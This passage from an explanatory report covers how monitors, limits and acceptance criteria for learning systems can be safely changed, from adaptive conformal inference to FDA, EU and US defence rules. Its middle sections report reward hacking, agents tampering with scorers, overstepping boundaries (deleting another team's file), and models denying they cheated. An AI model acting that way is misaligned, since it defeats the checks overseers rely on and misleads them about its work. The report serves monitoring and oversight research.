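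|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ)/(Tγ).

If the setting starts at 0.1 and γ is 0.005, the right-hand side is 181/*T*. The guarantee then allows a miss rate from 0 to about 28 per cent after 1,000 steps, and from 8.2 to 11.8 per cent after 10,000.

A larger γ tightens the bound and speeds up adaptation, but it makes the ranges less stable. With γ = 0.05, three misses in a row would lower the setting from 0.1 to below zero, and the next range would be infinite.

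Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily price volatility of 12 stocks, using γ = 0.005 and a target coverage of 90 per cent (coverage is the share of true values that fall inside the range). They show results for four stocks on which a fixed setting clearly failed, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. On these four, the adaptive method's coverage over two-year periods varied no more than chance would explain. The method also did well on the other eight.

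Adaptive conformal inference can also loosen a limit that is too cautious. *Green SARC* (2026), a paper on controlling the cost of AI agents, set a cost limit using short conversations and applied it to long ones. The fixed limit covered 98.8 per cent of cases instead of the intended 90, so it rejected work needlessly. The adaptive method reduced coverage to 90.0 per cent.

### What the long-run guarantee leaves out

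A correct average miss rate doesn't make any single range reliable. Suppose a vehicle's stopping distance falls inside the range 900 times on a dry floor, then outside it 100 times in a row on a wet one. The miss rate is exactly the promised 10 per cent. This sequence can occur under the update rule because the 900 hits raise the setting from 0.1 to 0.55 and the 100 misses lower it back to 0.1.

The method also maintains coverage when the model gets worse, by widening the ranges. If the vehicle's predictions of its stopping distance deteriorate, coverage can stay at 90 per cent while the range grows from 30 centimetres to two metres. A monitor that measures only coverage will not detect this, so it needs a separate limit on the width. Each update requires the true outcome, so the method adapts slowly where outcomes arrive late, as in lending.

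Later work has made the method adapt faster. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds over shorter periods without requiring engineers to know how fast conditions are changing. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) also revises how past errors enter the calculation, but the guarantee it inherits from the original method still holds only over the long run.

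Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, prove that a very tight long-run guarantee makes individual ranges worse when conditions are stable. Over a million stops, the number of misses for even a perfect 90 per cent range typically differs from 100,000 by about 300. With the settings above, adaptive conformal inference guarantees a difference of at most 181, which it can do only by sometimes making a good range too wide or too narrow.

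Gui and colleagues set a limit, shrinking in proportion to T^(−β), on the gap between actual and target coverage. For β up to ½, their method stays within the limit on any data and, on stable data, is as accurate as ordinary conformal prediction up to a constant factor. It uses the ordinary ranges and changes them only when the number of misses is about to break the limit. For larger β, the total error in coverage must grow at least as fast as T^β, compared with √T for the ordinary method. The error of adaptive conformal inference with shrinking adjustments grows faster than necessary, as T^((1+β)/2). Designers who expect long stable periods should therefore not demand the tightest possible long-run average.

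### Safer ways to make a change

Several procedures can make updates safer, but the evidence for them is uneven.

| Procedure | What it guards against | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed outer limit around an adaptive inner one | Limits that drift into danger | Simulated faults and test flights on NASA's F-15 |
| Updates only between episodes | Changing the claim while testing it | A proof about false alarms, with simulations |
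| Trial alongside the old criteria | A bad criterion taking control | One case study |
| Tests on held-out data | Forgetting old skills | A small simulation |
| Human approval | A bad update going in automatically | Part of a prototype, with no test of its effect |
| Rollback | A bad update staying in use | Designs, but no recorded use |

**Outer and inner limits.** The F-15's floating limiter used both moving and fixed limits. It paused learning at the edge of a moving window and disengaged the network outside a fixed range. In the clearance example, limits based on the last 100 passes could catch a sudden change, and the fixed minimum of 0.8 metres would catch the slow decline. Engineers may still need to revise the outer limit, but they should do so because they have learned more about the hazard, not because the vehicle has started to violate the limit.

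**Updates between episodes.** Cao and colleagues keep both the policy and its safety certificate fixed during each episode, such as one trip. Engineers can use the recorded trips to improve either one before the next episode. If they changed the certificate during an episode, the accumulated evidence would concern two different claims. Designers can divide a day's false-alarm allowance equally among its trips, but a system that runs indefinitely has no fixed number to divide by. One option is to halve the allowance each time, so that a total of 5 per cent gives 2.5 per cent to the first episode, 1.25 to the second, and so on. But by the tenth episode the alarm threshold has risen from 40 to more than 20,000, so the monitor needs far stronger evidence to detect a fault.

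Restarting the test on every trip can also hide a problem that recurs across trips. If the alarm threshold is 20 and the evidence reaches 10 on every trip, the alarm never goes off, even though the repeated pattern should concern the engineers. They can look for such patterns in the stored records. Cao and colleagues also warn that repairing a certificate with examples of its failures does not guarantee that the new version is valid everywhere.

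**Trials alongside the old criteria.** In a shadow trial, a new checker assesses real cases but cannot act on them. Nguyen and Tran (2026), in *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime*, ran one in a system where AI agents propose that a task is finished and a separate verifier decides whether to accept the claim. The new checker agreed with the existing rules in 1,526 of 1,548 cases (98.6 per cent), but only two of the 518 blocks it recommended were right. The two figures seem to cover different sets of cases. Nguyen and Tran kept the new checker's role advisory. Overall agreement can be high simply because most cases are easy to accept, so designers should examine the blocks separately.

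Nguyen and Tran present their work as a case study of one implementation. Nearly 98 per cent of the verification records came from a single reporting source, and only 17 events came from production use. No real rollback took place, so the trial provides no evidence that the recovery process works.

**Held-out tests and human approval.** In *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023) built a prototype for the US Navy, which wants software that can track activity on ships' decks as conditions change. The prototype keeps one set of model parameters in reserve while a second set goes on learning. By default, the learning set replaces the reserve set only if the learning set meets the performance standards, the reserve set is failing them, and a human supervisor approves. Operators can switch off the approval requirement, and they can also allow replacement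 whenever the reserve set performs worse than the learning set. A fixed test set checks for catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old skills as it learns new ones.

Goodman and colleagues tested the prototype on small images of digits that gradually rotated. Retraining made little difference when the images changed quickly, but it kept accuracy higher for longer when they changed slowly. The reported rates of change for the fast and slow tests overlap, so it is unclear how much change the system could handle. Each result was the average of three runs, and none of the tests measured what human approval added. The system couldn't measure its accuracy on new images, so it used confidence as a proxy.

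Rolling back to an old model is of little use if the limits and weights have changed since, so engineers need to save all three together. They also need to know that the old version still suits current conditions. For example, a speed policy from before the floor was resurfaced may perform worse than the faulty update.

### When refreshing a monitor makes it worse

If the monitor is a learned model, engineers may want to retrain it as the system changes. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) explains how retraining can damage a monitor that is working perfectly.

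They consider tasks where success requires two things, such as a correct answer in the required format. A checker is responsible only for the format, but engineers judge it by how well it separates fully successful outputs from failures. Their measure is AUC, the chance that the checker ranks a random success above a random failure. Let *q* be the share of failures that already have the right format. A perfect format checker ranks every success above a badly formatted failure, but it can only guess between a success and a well-formatted wrong answer. Its score is therefore

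AUC = (1 − q) × 1 + q × ½ = 1 − q/2.

In an experiment on school maths problems, training raised the share of successful answers from 30 to 65 per cent. The model also learned the format so well that *q* rose from 0.16 to 0.96. By the formula, a perfect checker's score falls from 0.92 to 0.52, which is close to guessing. The real checker's score fell from 0.92 to 0.51, although it still identified badly formatted answers with 99.5 per cent accuracy.

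Engineers who see such a fall may retrain the checker on the model's latest outputs. Those outputs contain hardly any badly formatted answers, so the checker can lose its ability to recognise them. If its training labels record only overall success, it also learns to predict correctness instead of format. In a preregistered test, this kind of retraining made a checker worse at catching the type of failure it was meant to detect in outputs from outside the current system, and more constraint violations got through. This happened in every split of the data, and keeping old failures in the training set prevented it.

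A camera monitor in the warehouse faces the same risk. If the vehicle now rarely comes close to workers, last month's images contain few examples of what the monitor is supposed to detect. Engineers should keep images of old near misses for both retraining and testing, and test each part of the monitor on the failures it is meant to catch.

### When the monitored score is also the training target

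A score that is accurate enough for monitoring may stop being accurate once a system learns to maximise it. Suppose the vehicle's clearance measure doesn't register low pallets. A planner that doesn't use the measure will pass close to a pallet now and then, and most of its scores will be right. A policy trained on the measure will take routes past low pallets more often because they score well, so more of its scores will be wrong.

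Researchers call this reward over-optimisation or, when the system exploits a particular flaw, reward hacking. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied it with two models, a proxy that supplied the training score and a "gold" model that stood in for true quality. With more optimisation, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell. A system with 6 billion parameters gained less from the training than one with 1.2 billion, but the gold score peaked at almost the same point for both. The paper cautions that this result contradicts some of the team's other findings.

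Training the proxy on more data raises the peak only slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) varied the number of human-style comparisons used to train the proxy from 600 to 300,000, and found that the best achievable gain in true quality grew with the square root of the logarithm of that number. If the gain is proportional to that quantity, this 500-fold increase in data raises it by only about 40 per cent. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain.

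A gold model is only a stand-in for the true score. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which software can calculate the true score exactly. A language model has to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request by naming the features of the request that determined the decision. One flawed checker tested only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision. It didn't penalise unnecessary ones, so a model could reliably pass by naming nearly every feature.

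After 150 training steps, the flawed checker's score was 0.940, but the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The model named about eight features in cases where three were enough. Training on the exact score instead raised the true score to 0.871 on average. An even simpler checker, which tested only whether the model stated the right decision, gave full marks almost immediately. The model then learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps because every answer received the same score.

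Arunkumar and colleagues also propose testing a checker before any training, by showing it pairs of answers and counting how often it prefers the worse one. The flawed checker did so 21 per cent of the time, and the simplest one did no better than guessing. The test helped predict which kind of problem would arise. The harm from the flawed checker recurred in all ten repeat runs and was statistically clear in seven, but its size varied for reasons the team could not explain. They also measured the effect of an out-of-date checker. Removing one rule changed 10 per cent of all decisions, and engineers could not have found this error without the current rules to compare against.

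Random errors in a score can do less harm than a score that measures the wrong thing. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a small language model on maths problems. When the reward was wrong at random 10 per cent of the time, the model achieved 91 and 106 per cent of the normal improvement in accuracy in two runs. When the reward depended only on the format of the answer, 97 per cent of answers had the right format, but the model achieved 30 and 16 per cent of the normal improvement in accuracy.

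*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a score that is always too high by the same amount still ranks every option correctly, so this flaw does no harm when choosing the highest-scoring option. It would still mislead a monitor that compares the score with a fixed minimum. Some other flaws can't be corrected with the information available in training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) identifies conditions under which correct and cheating answers receive the same reward and nothing else distinguishes them.

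### How often do agents cheat?

An agent can also exploit a check with no further training if it finds a way to pass without doing the task. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often this happens. The tracker covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data. It counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

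| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance, but small differences mean little. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. The rates also depend on the tasks. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models would not admit to cheating when asked, so a monitor can't rely on an agent's own account of how it finished a task.

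Counting cheats is difficult because human inspectors and AI judges can both miss them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids this problem by planting shortcuts in its tasks and using software to detect when a system takes one. This method counts the use of planted shortcuts reliably but can't count cheats nobody thought of.

Rejecting a cheat may not stop it from spreading. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six models. When agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they could see other agents' work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent still did.

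Agents that had once seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat again on a new problem with no earlier work visible (70 per cent did, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not seen one). Removing a cheat after other agents have seen it may therefore be too late, so designers of teams of agents should keep unchecked work out of the shared record.

### Is a separate measure worth its cost?

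Engineers can detect over-optimisation by keeping at least one measure of quality out of training. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends tracking the relationship between the training score and independent judgements of quality. If the score rises while its agreement with those judgements falls, engineers should treat this as an incident, even if no limit has been crossed. In the experiment by Arunkumar and colleagues, the training score alone showed no sign of a problem.

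Independent judgements take expert time, and engineers need more of them to detect smaller changes. Suppose experts agree with the automatic score on 90 per cent of decisions at first. Engineers need about 70 new judgements to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall to 80 per cent, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. At five minutes each, that is about 6 hours of expert time. Detecting a fall to 88 per cent takes about 1,500 judgements, or about 125 hours.

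Leaving these judgements out of training also has a drawback, because they could have improved the system. But once engineers train on the judgements, they are no longer independent evidence. The measure loses its independence more slowly if engineers repeatedly use it to choose between updates, because they will tend to pick versions that happen to benefit from its errors. Engineers can divide new judgements between training and monitoring, and replace the monitoring set from time to time.

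A separate measure is easiest to justify when the system trains on its own score or when undetected errors could hurt someone. For a frozen model that ranks news headlines, an occasional sample is probably enough. The warehouse vehicle learns every night and drives near people, so its designers should check it more thoroughly. Fixed cameras above the aisles could measure how close it comes to workers without using the vehicle's own sensors, and a person could review a random sample of passes each week, with extra reviews after every update. The cameras will also make mistakes, but the speed policy can't learn to exploit those mistakes as long as the camera measurements aren't used to train it or choose its updates.

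## What do regulators and standards say about changing the criteria?

Regulators usually approve a particular version of a product, because its test results apply only to that version. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears many medical devices through premarket notification, and the manufacturer has to notify the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Civil aviation follows a similar principle. *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, 2015), a report for NASA, explains that certification assumes engineers can completely specify and verify a system's correct behaviour before it operates.

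A system that keeps learning in use is no longer the version that was tested. The warehouse vehicle's speed policy changes every night, so if a regulator took three months to review one version, the vehicle would be about 90 versions ahead by the time it was approved. Regulators have therefore looked for something other than the model to hold fixed. The aviation standard fixes the limits around the model, while the FDA and the European Union allow changes that follow a plan written in advance. US defence guidance relies more on continued testing after the system enters service.

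### Fixed rules around a changing function

Under *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, the ASTM standard for monitors and fallbacks, designers set both the bound and the trigger threshold during design. Either may be static or dynamic. A dynamic threshold changes with the situation, but designers still set the rule for calculating it during design. For example, the warehouse vehicle's trigger distance, 0.5 + 0.3v + v²/4, grows with its speed, but the formula stays the same.

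Suppose the floor wears smooth and the brakes now slow the vehicle at only 1.5 m/s² instead of 2. The last term should become v²/3, which moves the trigger at 2 m/s from 2.10 to 2.43 metres. Under the standard's definitions, making that change is design work. The designers could have prepared for it by writing the last term as v²/(2a), where *a* is the braking strength the vehicle measured at its recent stops. The threshold would then adapt to the floor without a new formula. But they would have to verify the measurement, and they should cap *a* at 2 m/s² if they have never tested stronger braking. How far a limit can adapt in service therefore depends on how much the designers foresaw.

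The standard treats the monitored function differently, since one of its stated aims is to let manufacturers upgrade that function after initial certification with as few changes to the approval as possible. This is reasonable when the safety argument rests on the monitor and the fallback, because upgrading the function changes neither of them. The function may also adapt in flight, and one appendix applies the architecture to an unmanned aircraft with adaptive neural-network control.

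An upgrade still needs some checks because the new policy may reach the threshold more often, which would raise the false-alarm rate. ASTM also warns designers not to use monitoring to make up for a poorly designed function. Following the standard doesn't guarantee approval. When ASTM wrote it, aviation authorities had no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft with such functions.

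### Aircraft that learn in flight

Civil aviation research has been more cautious about the learning itself. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016) examined whether existing software standards could cover systems that change their behaviour in response to feedback. The FAA sponsored the report, but it does not represent FAA policy. At the time, industrial plants and missiles used adaptive systems, but civil aircraft did not.

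Wilkinson and colleagues found that adaptive systems vary too much for a general answer, so they assessed one example controller against each objective in DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software. They concluded that engineers may also need objectives for the system as a whole. The F-15 flights show why, because the aircraft's learning software could follow its update rule correctly while the changing weights reduced the stability margin. Checking the code against the rule would not reveal that problem.

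*Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), a NASA report written to inform the FAA, avoids the problem by covering only static models, which do not change in service. It still allows engineers to collect operational data for a set period or number of operations, train a new model offline and replace the old one with it. For the warehouse vehicle, this would mean replacing nightly updates with occasional releases that engineers test first.

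The European Union Aviation Safety Agency similarly limited its 2024 concept paper on machine learning to models that developers train offline and freeze before approval. In its roadmap of the same year, the FAA also treated models that learn in operation as a research topic. NASA's F-15 carried software that learned in flight, but it flew as a research aircraft without a civil certificate.

### The FDA's change control plans

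Since December 2022, section 515C of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has let medical device manufacturers get some changes approved in advance. A manufacturer does not need a new submission for a change that follows a predetermined change control plan the FDA has already authorised. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the FDA's current, non-binding guidance on these plans for devices that use AI. The FDA finalised it in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

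| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer writes | Example for a patient monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, the reason for it and how often it will happen | Retrain the alarm model once a year on new data from the same sensors |
| Modification protocol | How it will manage data, retrain, test and release the update, with acceptance criteria | Test on patients whose data played no part in training |
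| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how it will reduce the risks | Fewer needless alarms, but a risk of missing a patient in danger |

The FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. These changes may include retraining on new data of the same kind, accepting input from another make of scanner, or adapting the device to a particular group within the patients it already covers. The device must keep its original intended use.

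A plan can also cover updates that software makes automatically. The FDA will consider these case by case because they add complexity. It suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on automatic updates. If devices in different hospitals will adapt differently, the plan should describe the local conditions that justify a change.

### A worked example from intensive care

StarFish Medical, a consultancy, describes an example from the FDA's guidance in which software monitors intensive-care patients and raises an alarm at early signs of instability. The manufacturer's plan allows it to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided that sensitivity, the share of unstable episodes the model detects, falls by no more than a margin fixed in advance, which statisticians call a non-inferiority margin.

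As an invented example, suppose the authorised version detects 95 per cent of episodes and raises ten false alarms per patient per day. Under the plan, a new version may raise at most eight false alarms per patient per day, and its sensitivity may fall by at most 2 percentage points, to 93 per cent. Because a test covers only a sample of episodes, the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for sensitivity must also be above 93 per cent.

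| Retrained version | False alarms per day | Episodes detected | Sensitivity | Lower end of interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 950 of 1,000 | 95.0% | 93.6% | Pass |
| B | 6 | 940 of 1,000 | 94.0% | 92.5% | Fail |
| C | 7 | 190 of 200 | 95.0% | 92.0% | Fail |
| D | 9 | 960 of 1,000 | 96.0% | 94.8% | Fail |

Version B has the fewest false alarms, and its measured sensitivity is above 93 per cent, but its true sensitivity could be below that. Version D detects the most episodes but does not reduce false alarms enough. Version C performed as well as A in the test but fails because 200 episodes are too few to rule out a larger loss. The plan should fix the number of episodes in advance. Otherwise the manufacturer could keep adding episodes and stop as soon as a weak version happened to pass.

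The manufacturer can't move the floor under this plan, even if it thinks B's quieter alarms are worth a slightly higher risk of missed episodes. Moving the floor would change the plan itself, which requires a new submission to the FDA. The manufacturer would also need a new submission if version A turned out to predict instability 15 minutes before it starts and it wanted to advertise this, because the plan only covers improving the alarm for existing instability.

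### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act also exempts planned changes from a fresh assessment. A high-risk system must go through a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before its provider (usually the developer) puts it on the market. Under Article 43, a later change to a system that keeps learning is not a "substantial modification" if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation for that first assessment. An unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose is a substantial modification and requires a new assessment.

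This resembles the FDA's approach, but the providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems do the assessment themselves. A company that sells credit-scoring software, for example, can write its own plan for monthly retraining and check that the plan complies, without a regulator approving it first.

Article 15 requires providers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later learns from. For example, a lender whose model wrongly rates one district's applicants as poor risks will collect few repayment records there, so retraining may never correct the mistake. The lender could approve a small random share of borderline applicants to collect the missing records, though the Act does not prescribe a method.

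Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life and to check that it still complies. The provider's responsibility therefore continues after a planned update passes its test.

The Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, delayed them. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that form part of products under EU safety law. One reason for the delay was to give companies the necessary standards and guidelines before the requirements applied,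 according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

In general, these requirements apply to a high-risk system put on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. This could discourage a company from redesigning an old system even when its limits are out of date.

### Continued testing in US defence guidance

Two non-binding guidebooks published by the US Department of Defense in 2025 treat testing before release as insufficient. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) calls fixed test configurations "a thing of the past" for systems that engineers continually retrain. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) describes test results for a system that learns in use as only a "snapshot". In its example, a vehicle gets stuck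 on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. Testers would then need to check whether it also avoids brown ground that it could safely cross.

Both guidebooks recommend runtime assurance, in which a monitor can take control from the learned model. The February guidebook sets out what testers should verify:

- The monitor can tell, in real time, when the model is dependable.
- Switching to the alternative and back is quick and reliable.
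- The alternative performs well enough in the situations where it takes over.
- The components do not interact in harmful ways.
- A person who serves as the alternative can respond despite fatigue or divided attention.
- The whole arrangement works with the power and cooling available.

The third check is easy to get wrong because a fallback that succeeds on 99 per cent of ordinary trips may do much worse on the difficult trips where the monitor activates it. The September guidebook adds that engineers may struggle to define a safety boundary that depends on many quantities and to check it in real time.

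The September guidebook recommends that, after release, systems be monitored continuously and tested regularly in realistic scenarios and by red teams, which deliberately try to make the system fail. The February guidebook advises programmes to keep test staff and equipment that they might otherwise cut once a system enters service. It also advises them to choose measures that show when drift justifies retraining. A revised model may need new validation, and some weapon systems may need recertification.

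The criteria can also change over time. The September guidebook recommends specifying acceptable ranges of behaviour before deployment, but it also describes task-based certification. As in the stages of a pilot's training, testers certify a system for a few tasks at first and add more as the evidence grows. In the warehouse, the owner might approve the vehicle for empty aisles, then for aisles with trained staff, and only later for aisles open to visitors.

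### Who may change a limit, a weight or a step cap?

| Setting | Who may make the change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft under the ASTM standard | Designers, subject to the aviation authority's approval | Response times, false-alarm rates and the conditions the monitor and fallback cover |
| US medical devices | The manufacturer, within a plan the FDA has authorised | The plan's own tests and acceptance criteria |
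| EU high-risk systems | The provider, if it documented the change at the first assessment | Technical documentation and data from use |
| US defence systems | The programme's approving authorities, with advice from testers | New tests, data from operations and sometimes recertification |

In each setting, the effect of a change matters more than whether engineers call it a limit, a weight or a step cap. Suppose the warehouse vehicle followed the ASTM standard and its designers cut the planner's cap from 5,000 steps to 3,000. The planner is part of the monitored function, so the safety limits could stay the same. But if the fallback also had a planner, and raising that planner's cap slowed the fallback's response by 0.1 seconds, the trigger distance at 2 m/s would have to grow by 20 centimetres.

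Changing a weight can likewise affect the monitor. If the monitor accepts only paths that score higher than stopping, new weights change which paths it accepts, so the designers would have to treat them as a change to both the planner and the monitor's criterion.

The February Department of Defense guidebook argues that developers should not choose such trade-offs alone. In its example, a contractor earns more if its chemical-attack detector detects more attacks. This gives the contractor an incentive to make the detector so sensitive that false alarms make it useless on real missions. Commanders know how false alarms affect their missions, so the weights should reflect their preferences, and testers should warn the programme's managers if the weights do not.

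The FDA gives a learning system the most room to change itself, because its guidance allows automatic updates. But people still set the acceptance criteria beforehand, and the software cannot relax them so that its own update passes.

### Are advance plans too permissive or too rigid?

Many small changes, each within the plan, could add up to a large decline. If the plan allows each version of the intensive-care software to be 2 percentage points less sensitive than the one before, five updates could lower its sensitivity from 95 to 85 per cent. Comparing every new version with the first authorised one prevents this, because the minimum sensitivity stays at 93 per cent.

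An overall sensitivity figure can also hide a loss in a small group of patients, just as an average miss rate can hide failures on wet floors. The FDA asks manufacturers to explain how their data represent different groups of patients, but a plan would need to set a minimum sensitivity for each important group to rule out such a loss. Small groups provide fewer test cases, so it would take longer to show that sensitivity meets the minimum for them.

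The AI Act's self-assessment could let a provider write a plan broad enough to cover almost any change. Authorities can examine the documentation later, and the provider must keep monitoring the system, but those checks may come after people have lost loans or jobs. The FDA, by contrast, reviews a plan before anyone uses it.

Manufacturers may find the plans too narrow instead. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) notes that the FDA's final guidance hardly altered the types of change that the draft had allowed. A plan can't cover a problem the company has not foreseen, such as a new treatment that changes patients' vital signs. The company can still make an ordinary submission, so apart from the work of writing it, a narrow plan leaves the company no worse off than if it had none. The delay from an ordinary submission matters most when the current version is already causing harm. Companies can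 reduce that risk by planning a safe response as well as improvements, such as telling hospitals when to stop relying on the software.

It is unclear whether the plans save time in practice. Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review*, a trade report, suggests that companies may wait to see how the scheme works, because there is little public information on whether it delivers the faster updates they want.
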